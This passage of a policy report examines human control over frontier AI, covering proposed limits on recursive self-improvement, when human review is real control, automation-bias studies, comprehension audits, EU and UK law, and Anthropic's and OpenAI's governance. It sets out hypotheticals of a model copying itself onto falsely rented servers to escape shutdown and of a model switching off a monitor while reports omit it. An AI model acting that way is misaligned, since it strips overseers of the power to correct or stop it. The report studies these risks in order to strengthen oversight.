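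| Call for Control, President of the Republic of Finland | Frontier models | Blank | Testing before deployment; no pass mark | Independent evaluators; perhaps an international institution | States meet when a model crosses a threshold; otherwise blank |
| Pro-Human Declaration, The News International | Powerful systems and the pursuit of superintelligence | "Humans"; scientists and the public for superintelligence | Immediate shutdown; scientific consensus and public support | Not reported | Superintelligence work stays halted; criminal penalties after catastrophic harm |
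| AI Safety Connect conference, El Cronista | Advanced AI systems | Not reported | Inspection; a means of emergency shutdown | Inspectors, not further identified | Emergency shutdown; who orders it is not reported |
| Capability limits, OpenAI | How far AI exceeds human intelligence | "Society", and developers through shared standards | Perplexity, other evaluations and monitorability; no figures | Blank | No progress past the threshold; no penalty |
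| Line against full recursive self-improvement, Amodei | A model's part in building its successor | People involved in development; how many or how senior is not reported | A wait of 60 to 90 days, with testing; measure of "full" not reported | Public agencies or licensed testers | They could block training or deployment |

Amodei's row is the most complete, but it describes a law that no legislature has passed. Diario TI observes that the companies' proposals of 30 November differ most in who decides, with OpenAI relying on agreement between developers and Amodei on legislation. The proposals otherwise overlap, and Amodei has welcomed OpenAI's use of perplexity as a step towards a common measure.

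### Passing one test and failing another

People can have the power to stop an AI system without taking part in each step of its work. In October Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits, some of them better than published designs by a factor of ten or more. According to Business Standard, the model proposed a design, received a score from an automated evaluator and tried again, with no human input between rounds. People had chosen the task, and presumably an engineer could have ended the run at any time. That would satisfy a rule requiring an off switch, but a rule requiring a person in each step would forbid the experiment, even though a faulty circuit design on a computer does little harm.

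A person can also take part in every step without being able to tell when something is going wrong. For example, a researcher might have to approve every change a model makes to its successor's training code. If she reads 300 changes a day, understands perhaps a third of them and approves them all, the British guardrail fails. The Stack reports that the UN's scientific advisers have a similar worry about AI agents, whose speed and scale are turning human checks into a formality.

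A ceiling on capability does not protect against a system below that ceiling that escapes its developer's control. A model well below any threshold for superintelligence might copy itself onto servers rented under a false name, and its developer might never find all the copies. The model would be within OpenAI's limits, but nobody could reliably shut it down. A far more capable model might run on one isolated machine with a guard beside the power supply. That model would pass a simple shutdown test but still exceed OpenAI's ceiling.

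Public consent to an AI system is independent of whether people can control it. A parliament could vote, after an honest debate, to fund a system that no one can switch off once it is running. A company could keep excellent control over a model that most voters would have forbidden if asked.

### What the formulations say about the running case

In the running case, a company wants its newest, unreleased model to help develop the next one under its researchers' supervision.

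Amodei's principles are the clearest on this point. Under them, the company may go ahead because people remain involved, so this is not full self-improvement. If the model was much more capable than its predecessors, the company would first have to wait 60 to 90 days, during which the outside testers could block it.

The British guardrails would permit the work if the researchers could tell when the model was going wrong and step in, but Burnham has not said what evidence would show this or who could refuse permission. Under the 22 leaders' call, what the company must do depends on whether internal use counts as deployment. If it does, the company must test the model first and give independent evaluators access, but the call would not stop it from proceeding if they advised against the plan. The AI Safety Connect demands have a similar gap, since an inspector might confirm that a shutdown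 mechanism works but have no reported say over the project.

Under OpenAI's proposal, the decision is undetermined for a different reason. The company would have to demonstrate monitorability if its model had reached the first threshold, but nobody has said where that threshold is. OpenAI's September position does not settle the decision either, because it concerns fully autonomous self-improvement and this project has human supervisors.

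The Pro-Human Declaration comes closest to forbidding the work. Its prohibition on self-replication probably does not apply, because a model that helps to design its successor is helping to make a different model, which is not quite replicating itself. The halt on superintelligence would apply if the company were openly trying to build it, but might not apply to a competitor that did the same research and described its goal as better office software. Brakel's demand for an immediate limit on recursive self-improvement would cover both companies if he means the broad definition.

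So one statement permits the decision after a delay, one might prohibit it, and the other four do not determine the answer. As Business Standard points out, nobody has yet agreed on how to decide when it is safe to let a model help train the next one.

### Control as setting and achieving goals

All these statements treat control as something people have over an AI system or its developer. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) disputes this starting point and argues that much of the literature warns about losing control without first establishing what control is. The paper defines control as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone desires, or a set of such states. The condition about foregone conclusions excludes trivial cases, such as wanting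 the sun to rise tomorrow, in which a person gets what they want without controlling it.

On this account an "entity", which may be a person, a company or all of humanity, sets the goals and uses a "system" to pursue them. Being in control requires four things:

- The entity can set goals and change them later.
- The system has a working control loop, meaning that it senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes.
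- It has "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of its parts are sufficiently aligned with the overall goal and with each other.

In the running case, the company can use this to find faults that it could not locate from the instruction to "keep a human in control". Suppose the company wants a stronger model whose reasoning people can still read. Its tests have to detect a change that makes the reasoning harder to follow, someone has to decide what to do about it, and an engineer has to be able to undo the change before training builds on it. With 20 researchers and 5,000 experiments a week, the company may lack the variety to respond even if its off-switch works. The model may also have been rewarded only for test scores, in which case part of the system is pursuing a goal that conflicts with the company's.

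The definition also requires saying who is in control and at what level. The company might be in control, setting its goal and achieving it, while a public that wanted slower progress had no control because it could neither sense what the company was doing nor intervene. Chin and colleagues also distinguish humans losing control from AI gaining it. If automated trading disrupted food supplies, people could lose the ability to feed themselves without any machine seizing power. They think that systems far below superintelligence can cause losses of control in this sense, and that such losses have long been possible.

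This breadth is a disadvantage for anyone writing a rule. A regulator of AI cannot take responsibility for everything that keeps people from achieving their goals, such as a drought that hurts a farmer. An inspector can ask an engineer to halt a training run and watch what happens, but checking whether humanity can set plausible goals and reliably achieve them is much harder.

The definition can also miss people's dependence on a machine. Suppose a very capable AI system gave people whatever they asked for, and nobody could correct it or switch it off. People would set goals and achieve them for as long as the system kept doing this. Chin and colleagues could reply that this is not reliable, because the system might stop. But after 30 untroubled years many people would call it reliable, and they would still depend on a system they could not control. A definition based on the power to direct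 or stop the system would capture what they lack better than one based on their record of achieving goals.

The new definition is therefore better for finding out why control is missing and asking whose control is at stake, but "control over" remains more practical for rules about training or using a model.

### Objections to the formulations

The usual account of self-improvement assumes that a capable AI would choose to improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026). He doubts that self-improvement deserves so much attention and warns that a narrow focus on minor dangers could lead people to overlook the greatest ones. His argument weakens Amodei's line less than it first appears to, because in the running case the company has told the model to help build a successor, so the model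 does not need to want anything. But Salib's warning still applies, since a rule about successors would not stop a model from helping a criminal attack a hospital.

Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, has argued that the recent security incidents were mainly engineering failures and do not point to existential risk. He may be right about the incidents, but engineers still need to notice and stop such failures. His view is therefore a far stronger argument against limiting how capable AI systems can become than against giving people the power to intervene.

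Critics of Bengio's ban doubt that anyone could enforce it, because governments would have to monitor training systems and computing infrastructure around the world. Enforcing OpenAI's ceiling would require the same monitoring. Brakel sensibly proposes that states invest in hardware that could verify compliance with an international agreement, but this implies that the technology is not ready.

The most serious objection is that no wording binds a developer unless someone else can apply it. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reported that more than 200 prominent signatories asked in September 2025 for international "red lines" by the end of 2026. A year later, about 400 scientists were still arguing that voluntary commitments were not enough, and they called for an international body to oversee containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks,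 according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). A few days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had said that the AI Act was sufficient for the risks from rogue systems.

The objection is correct, but the wording still matters, because a judge needs something to apply and some of these formulations would be much easier to apply than others. An official enforcing the British guardrail could plant a fault in a training run, see whether the staff noticed it, and time how long they took to stop the run. OpenAI's limit would be harder to enforce, because the official would first have to find out where the limit was.

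## When does a human review count as control, and when is it a formality?

A developer could meet many demands for human control by appointing someone to approve its important decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human to an automated decision does not by itself improve outcomes, and that organisations should not use the human to avoid accountability for the system. A review counts as control if it can change or stop a bad decision before the decision takes effect; otherwise it is a formality, even if the reviewer is senior.

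### What a reviewer needs

Six conditions have to hold together:

- The reviewer has the relevant information, including results that count against approval.
- The reviewer understands it well enough to recognise a flaw.
- There is time to look for flaws before the decision takes effect.
- The reviewer has the authority to refuse, and the refusal holds.
- The reviewer does not depend on whoever wants the approval.
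- The organisation has something workable to do if the answer is no.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have enough control to carry it out. Independence and a workable alternative are easier to overlook, because a company can appoint a competent reviewer, give her a veto and still make it very hard for her to use it.

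In the running case, suppose the company's safety lead has to approve the research manager's plan. She will probably read a report by the manager's team or the model itself, rather than the test logs. If the report gives an average score and leaves out three runs in which the model switched off a monitor, she has no reason to object.

She might also receive all the evidence and fail to understand it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects signs that this is already a problem at frontier developers. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. The paper also notes that Anthropic's definition of a research task that Claude "leads" requires a human to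 supervise the work and approve the outputs, but not to understand them.

Relying on AI may weaken the skills that reviewers need. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without making them much faster on average.

A reviewer can run out of time because a manager wants an answer by the next morning, or because there is too much to approve. A researcher who approves 300 changes in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, if she does nothing else.

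A reviewer may also see the flaw and be unable to act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it. If the safety lead can only advise, as the review bodies at some AI companies do, the chief executive can go ahead despite her objection, and she will still be on record as the reviewer if something goes wrong.

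A reviewer's veto is worth less if the research manager controls her budget or next promotion. Test results are often ambiguous, and even an honest reviewer finds it easier to accept the reassuring interpretation when the other one would start a fight with her boss.

If refusing a training plan would leave thousands of chips idle, everyone involved will feel pressure to find reasons to approve it. The pressure is lower if they have prepared a fallback, such as continuing with the previous model or running a small trial on an isolated copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked annotations suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. This suggests that even a little extra effort affects reviewers, and refusing a training plan takes much more effort than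 correcting an annotation.

### A simple model of detection and halting

The conditions affect two different chances. Information, understanding and time mainly affect whether a reviewer detects a flaw. Authority, independence and a workable alternative mainly affect whether detection leads to a halt. As a simple illustration:

P(stop) = P(detect) × P(halt, given detection)

Here P(stop) is the chance that the review stops a flawed decision. All the numbers below are invented.

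| Arrangement | Detects the flaw | Detection leads to a halt | Review stops the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled adviser without authority | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| The same adviser, who now never misses a flaw | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Average reviewer with authority | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Two average reviewers with authority and separate evidence | 75% | 80% | 60% |
| Two average reviewers with authority and the same AI-written summary | 58% | 80% | 47% |

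The skilled adviser adds little because people rarely act on what she finds. Even if she found every flaw, the chance of a halt would rise by one percentage point. It would rise to 72% if she kept her current skill but had the average reviewer's authority.

If two reviewers work from separate evidence and each misses half of all flaws, both will miss a given flaw a quarter of the time, so together they detect 75%. Now suppose both rely on the same AI-written summary, which mentions a given flaw 60% of the time, and each reviewer notices a mentioned flaw five times in six. Each still detects 50% of flaws alone, but neither can find a flaw the summary omits, so together they detect 0.6 × (1 − 1/6 × 1/6), or about 58%. The second reviewer raises the detection rate by about eight percentage points instead of 25. Even a committee of ten reading the same summary could not detect more than 60%.

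The model leaves out the downside of stopping sound decisions. It also treats the two chances as independent, when they probably affect each other, because a reviewer who expects to be overruled has less reason to read carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

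### How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Governments relied on human reviewers long before language models were common. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents on tools such as the risk scores judges use when deciding whom to release before trial. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven precisely defined "meaningful", but they suggested three components. Reviewers should be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on its recommendation.

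Green then compared these expectations with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that the vast majority of the evidence contradicted them. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges did disagree with risk scores, but often to detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. In contrast, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Authority to override an algorithm is necessary for control, but it does not guarantee better decisions.

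Green worried that a nominal reviewer makes a bad algorithm look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. He wanted agencies to present evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to obtain public approval. The evidence requirement would make sense for AI developers too. A company that cites human review as a safeguard should be able to show how often its reviewers catch mistakes.

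Automation bias is excessive deference to a machine. It leads people to overlook problems the machine has not flagged and to follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested a similar effect with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. The fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to the European Commission's account of the study (EU Policy Lab, 2025). For discrimination, improving the system helped more than relying on the person supervising it.

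Recent medical experiments more closely resemble the safety lead's job, because experts had to judge fluent text from a language model. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The experimenters randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% consulted it, and those exposed to flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course in using AI.

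*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that cites its sources. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw the assistant's answer and citations and could change their minds. Across 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

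When the assistant was wrong and the physician had initially been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and because the physicians judged the citations themselves, the study does not prove that the citations caused the difference. Still, it suggests that a report full of references to test logs might persuade the safety lead that a false conclusion is well supported. A colleague reading the same references could easily make the same mistake.

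Human review can improve when reviewers see estimates of how accurate the AI's advice is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Three other language models from different families produced the case ratings. A developer could copy the method, but it would help less if the checking models tended to make the same errors as the model they checked.

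The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while several of the other nine paid online workers to make judgments in which they had no stake. AI researchers checking their own company's code may therefore do better than the average experimental subject. The medical trials are a reason not to be too confident of this, although their participants were not treating real patients.

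### Reviewing twice as much code

Experiments can show whether people notice planted errors, but not how review changes when a company produces far more work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which a colleague traditionally reviews before the company merges it.

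Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Total volume tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Humans still approved about half without commenting. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

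Even so, the company merged almost as large a share of its pull requests as before, and the share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. These figures alone are not enough to conclude that losing human review made no difference.

The merge rate is poor evidence for that conclusion. It shows that the extra changes went into the product instead of piling up, but a reviewer who approves everything also produces a high merge rate. Reverts are more informative, because developers would probably have had to undo a larger share of the changes if weaker review had let through many obvious faults. He and colleagues reasonably treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

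However, developers revert a change only after somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo it rather than repair it. The rate can stay flat while undiscovered security holes accumulate or the code becomes harder to maintain. It is also a share of a growing number of pull requests, and reverts per developer rose, though more slowly than the number of pull requests. The figures are consistent with several explanations. A company's AI reviewers may be catching what people used to catch, its faults may not have surfaced yet, or human review may never have caught much. Planting known faults and counting how many each kind of reviewer found would help to separate these explanations.

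At the company, changes labelled as AI-written were about as likely to receive human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Since the target was set, they had also received about 9% more human comments and taken about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. The decline in review therefore seems to have come from the total volume of work rather than from more lenient treatment of AI-written code.

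Studies of other code support the same conclusion, though less clearly. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests written by a human with AI were closed without explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. Reviewing some of the code can therefore take more work, which makes it harder to review the rest. Bodkin and colleagues also found that the number of human review comments per line was falling in leading open-source AI projects, and was far lower for automated accounts.

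None of these projects is a frontier developer's private research, and He and colleagues studied a company that sells customer support software. A fault in that software can cause a complaint within days, while a change that makes a successor model's reasoning harder to follow might not cause one for months. A low revert rate would therefore give the safety lead even weaker evidence.

### Testing whether anyone understands the work

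Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test the people who approve AI-written work. An auditor chooses a piece of research, such as a change to a training recipe, and questions the people responsible in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. Together, they must explain the design, what the software does and why they made the main decisions. They do not have to explain the inner workings of a model, since nobody in the industry can do that fully.

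If they fail, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until they fix the failure. Repeated failures would suspend the team's authority to release anything. In the simple model, the audits are meant to make detection more likely, and the halt is specified in advance.

If a fraction f of the work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance requires 17 audits if the failure rate is 25%, and 90 if it is 5%. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation assumes failures are independent. Failures may instead cluster in one overworked team, and random audits could then miss the problem more often.

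The audits are also unlikely to catch a particular dangerous change. If a developer completes 1,000 pieces of work in a quarter and auditors choose 17 at random, a given change has a 1.7% chance of being audited. Auditors can improve the odds by looking for warning signs. The audits are better suited to their main purpose, which is to discover whether staff have generally lost track of their work. But the company's own engineering and research leaders would enforce the pause. A team could also understand its work perfectly and still make a reckless decision.

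### Legal tests of nominal review

European data protection law has faced the problem of nominal human review for years. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Green points out that this wording gives organisations a reason to add a person who approves whatever the computer recommends, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated.

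Regulators tried to prevent human review from becoming a formality. The EU's data protection working party wrote in 2018 that human oversight had to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". Britain's data protection regulator added that Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to a decision that a human has merely "rubber-stamped".

The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. It argued that it only produced the score and that the bank decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness in the EU's AI Act, cites the case as one of two in which the court linked human intervention with fairness.

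The court's test is useful because it depends on the machine's influence rather than on whether a human was present. One could apply the same test to a safety committee that approves every plan its model's report recommends. A high rate of agreement wouldn't show whether the committee was exercising control, since the reports might all be right. The committee's response to a wrong report would be better evidence.

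Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The act does not fully define "meaningful", but it lets a minister make regulations about which cases qualify. It also allows more solely automated decisions than before, provided that people can contest them and obtain human intervention.

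Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Bodkin and colleagues note that the law does not clearly specify how much an overseer must understand. It also does not require overseers to be independent of the managers who want to use the system.

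For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate verification matters because, as the shared summary showed, two people who trust the same output do not provide two independent checks.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates for high-risk duties are 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, 2 August 2028.

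Neither the data protection tests nor Article 14 would normally govern the safety lead's decision. Article 22 and the British act protect people from decisions made about them individually, such as a loan refusal. A decision to train a model is not about any particular person, though it may eventually affect millions. Article 14 covers systems intended for high-risk uses, such as hiring or border control, and a model that writes its successor's training code inside a laboratory is not normally one of these. The EU has separate powers over general-purpose models. The legal tests for human review are therefore more developed for loan decisions than for the approval of a frontier training run.

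### Control without approving every action

Requiring a human to approve every action can make control worse. If a model runs 200 experiments an hour, a reviewer has 18 seconds for each, and a dangerous experiment may look much like the rest. The reviewer would do better to decide in advance what the model may do and practise stopping it.

People are "over the loop" when they set a system's objectives and review its overall performance without approving each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term alongside the more familiar "in the loop" and "on the loop". Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone is not a permanent loss of human power, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

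In the running case, the safety lead might let the model use a fixed number of chips to run experiments on an isolated copy of the company's research code, with permission that expires after 48 hours unless she renews it. The model would have no internet access and could not change its own permissions or the real training run. She could also arrange an unannounced drill in which an engineer plants a fault. If the staff took 40 minutes to notice the fault and five more to stop the model, a model running 200 experiments an hour would complete about 150 in that time. If all 150 stayed on the isolated copy, the company could delete them.

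Drills would also let the company replace the invented numbers in the simple model with measurements. Suppose engineers planted 20 faults, staff noticed 14, and seven of those led to a halt. The chance of detecting a fault would be about 70%, the chance that a detected fault led to a halt would be 50%, and the overall chance of stopping a fault would be 35%. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and others, oversight red-teaming, in which an organisation directs an AI system to subvert the organisation's own research and checks whether the oversight catches it. They add that this mainly tests automated oversight, not what the humans understand. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones.

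This is a strong case against measuring control by whether a human approves each action. It is strongest when the harm would stay within the limits and the company could reverse it. Reversing it may no longer be possible once the model's work goes into its successor, so that transfer deserves its own review, with time to examine what is about to leave the isolated copy.

People may also stop checking the agents' work. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption in which hundreds or thousands of agents run and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception". He placed Anthropic one stage earlier and moving towards it. Bodkin and colleagues object that nothing at either stage verifies that humans understand the work. Monitoring by exception also catches only the problems that set off an alarm. And once a company relies on its agents for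 most of its research, stopping them disrupts more of its work, so managers may be slower to do it.

Setting the limits still needs a proper review, even if the individual experiments do not. The safety lead can give one careful answer about chips, time and access far more easily than 200 an hour. But her answer is only advice if the research manager can extend the 48-hour limit without asking her.

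## How do AI companies review their own training and release decisions?

Most frontier developers have a safety lead or equivalent, whose job they describe in a safety framework. This is a published policy on which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Typically an officer or committee assesses the model and an executive decides whether to proceed. A board of directors supervises the executive, and at Anthropic and OpenAI another body helps choose the board. But management can ordinarily start or continue a training run without anyone else's consent.

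### Anthropic: two people decide

Under the 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decisions on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may go on to develop or deploy. The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives reports of breaches. The policy describes the officer as a member of staff but does not specify who appoints them or what happens if they and the chief executive disagree.

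The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Both must approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger given what other developers' models already do. They therefore vote on a plan that management considers dangerous but no worse than its competitors', but not on one it considers safe. The rule covers the argument that a company under commercial pressure would find most tempting. But management writes the argument, so it largely determines whether the board gets a vote. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis of the February version, suggested requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain capability.

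The policy also covers internal deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on reviewing models before staff use them. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of reaching that conclusion. If it reached that conclusion on the day training ended, its trial rule would allow capability research to begin after 14 days, 16 days before the public analysis was due.

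Anthropic sends outside reviewers the Risk Report within a week of giving it to the board and asks for their public comments within 30 days, so their criticism could arrive 37 days after the board learned of a decision that management had already made. This review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would consider important. The trust can also request a review at any time. According to Anthropic (2026), the trust gained that power in April, along with the power to approve the choice of reviewers.

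A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about the company's progress and the other is about a single model. But outside review is compulsory only when a particular model crosses the threshold, so the statement to investors may not trigger one.

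At least 200 Anthropic employees see the unredacted reports. Staff can report breaches anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board receives quarterly updates on reported breaches. About once a year a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

### What Anthropic's stock market listing changed

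Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The new share structure mainly affects who chooses the directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the trust will elect a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes for the remaining directors and on shareholder proposals generally. The founders vote as a bloc through a single share, which a majority of the seven directs, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders can therefore outvote all outside investors on those matters.

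NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. A spokesperson had already said in December 2023, in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust could not remove any employee. To stop a training run, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and the directors would then have to instruct or dismiss the chief executive. This process might work in a dispute over the company's general direction, but it is far too slow for a decision about next week's experiments.

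The trust's majority may also be less secure than it sounds. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a secondary account, the trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the nominee needs the consent of a nominating committee that the founders are expected to control. If this is right, the trustees can fill only three of the seven seats without the founders' cooperation. The Standard reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, will sit on the committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such committees but exempts "controlled companies", which include Anthropic because of the trust's power over the board.

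The trustees' independence is better protected. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangements are meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. The board chose the first trustees in 2023, and under the original design the trustees elect their successors.

The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Press accounts of the filing do not mention any power the committee has to block a model.

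Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the interests of shareholders and the public. It warned investors that it might delay or abandon profitable opportunities, so a shareholder who objects to a safety pause will find it harder to claim surprise. But the law does not require the directors to ensure any particular level of safety. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say the filing gives the company wide leeway to judge its own benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly.

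### OpenAI: a committee that can halt a release

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can reject the group's recommendation. The framework applies mainly to deployment, but it also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches "Critical", its highest level. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules, so some of these details may change.

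The board's Safety and Security Committee can review management's decisions, and it owes some of its strength to two state attorneys general. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in October 2025 it completed a restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the plan in court. They agreed not to oppose it on several conditions:

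- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and may attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
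- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

On paper, this committee has more power to refuse than any other reviewer at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Management cannot overrule it, and it does not have to show that the company broke its own rules. However, the conditions mention halting a release but not a training run. In the running case, nobody plans to release the model, so the committee's clearest power would not apply.

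The committee's independence also depends on the Foundation. At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation's board and the company's were almost identical. Sam Altman sat on both, and the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was the only Foundation director who was not on the company's board. The attorneys general required the Foundation to have a second director who was not on the company's board within a year. Even with two, most of the people supervising the company for the Foundation would also sit on the company's board.

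### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind belongs to Google and has no trust or nonprofit above it. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level may go on general release only after an internal governance body accepts the argument that it is safe. The company extended this approach to large-scale internal deployment for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. That would cover the running case more directly than OpenAI's committee does. An earlier version of the framework named several councils, all inside Google, that might do the review.

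*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation nonprofit METR, compared 12 companies' policies. Eight had conditions for halting deployment, seven had conditions for halting development, and ten had some provision for accountability. Meta's policy had all three, while xAI's draft had none. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. Several companies have revised their policies since the comparison was made in March 2025.

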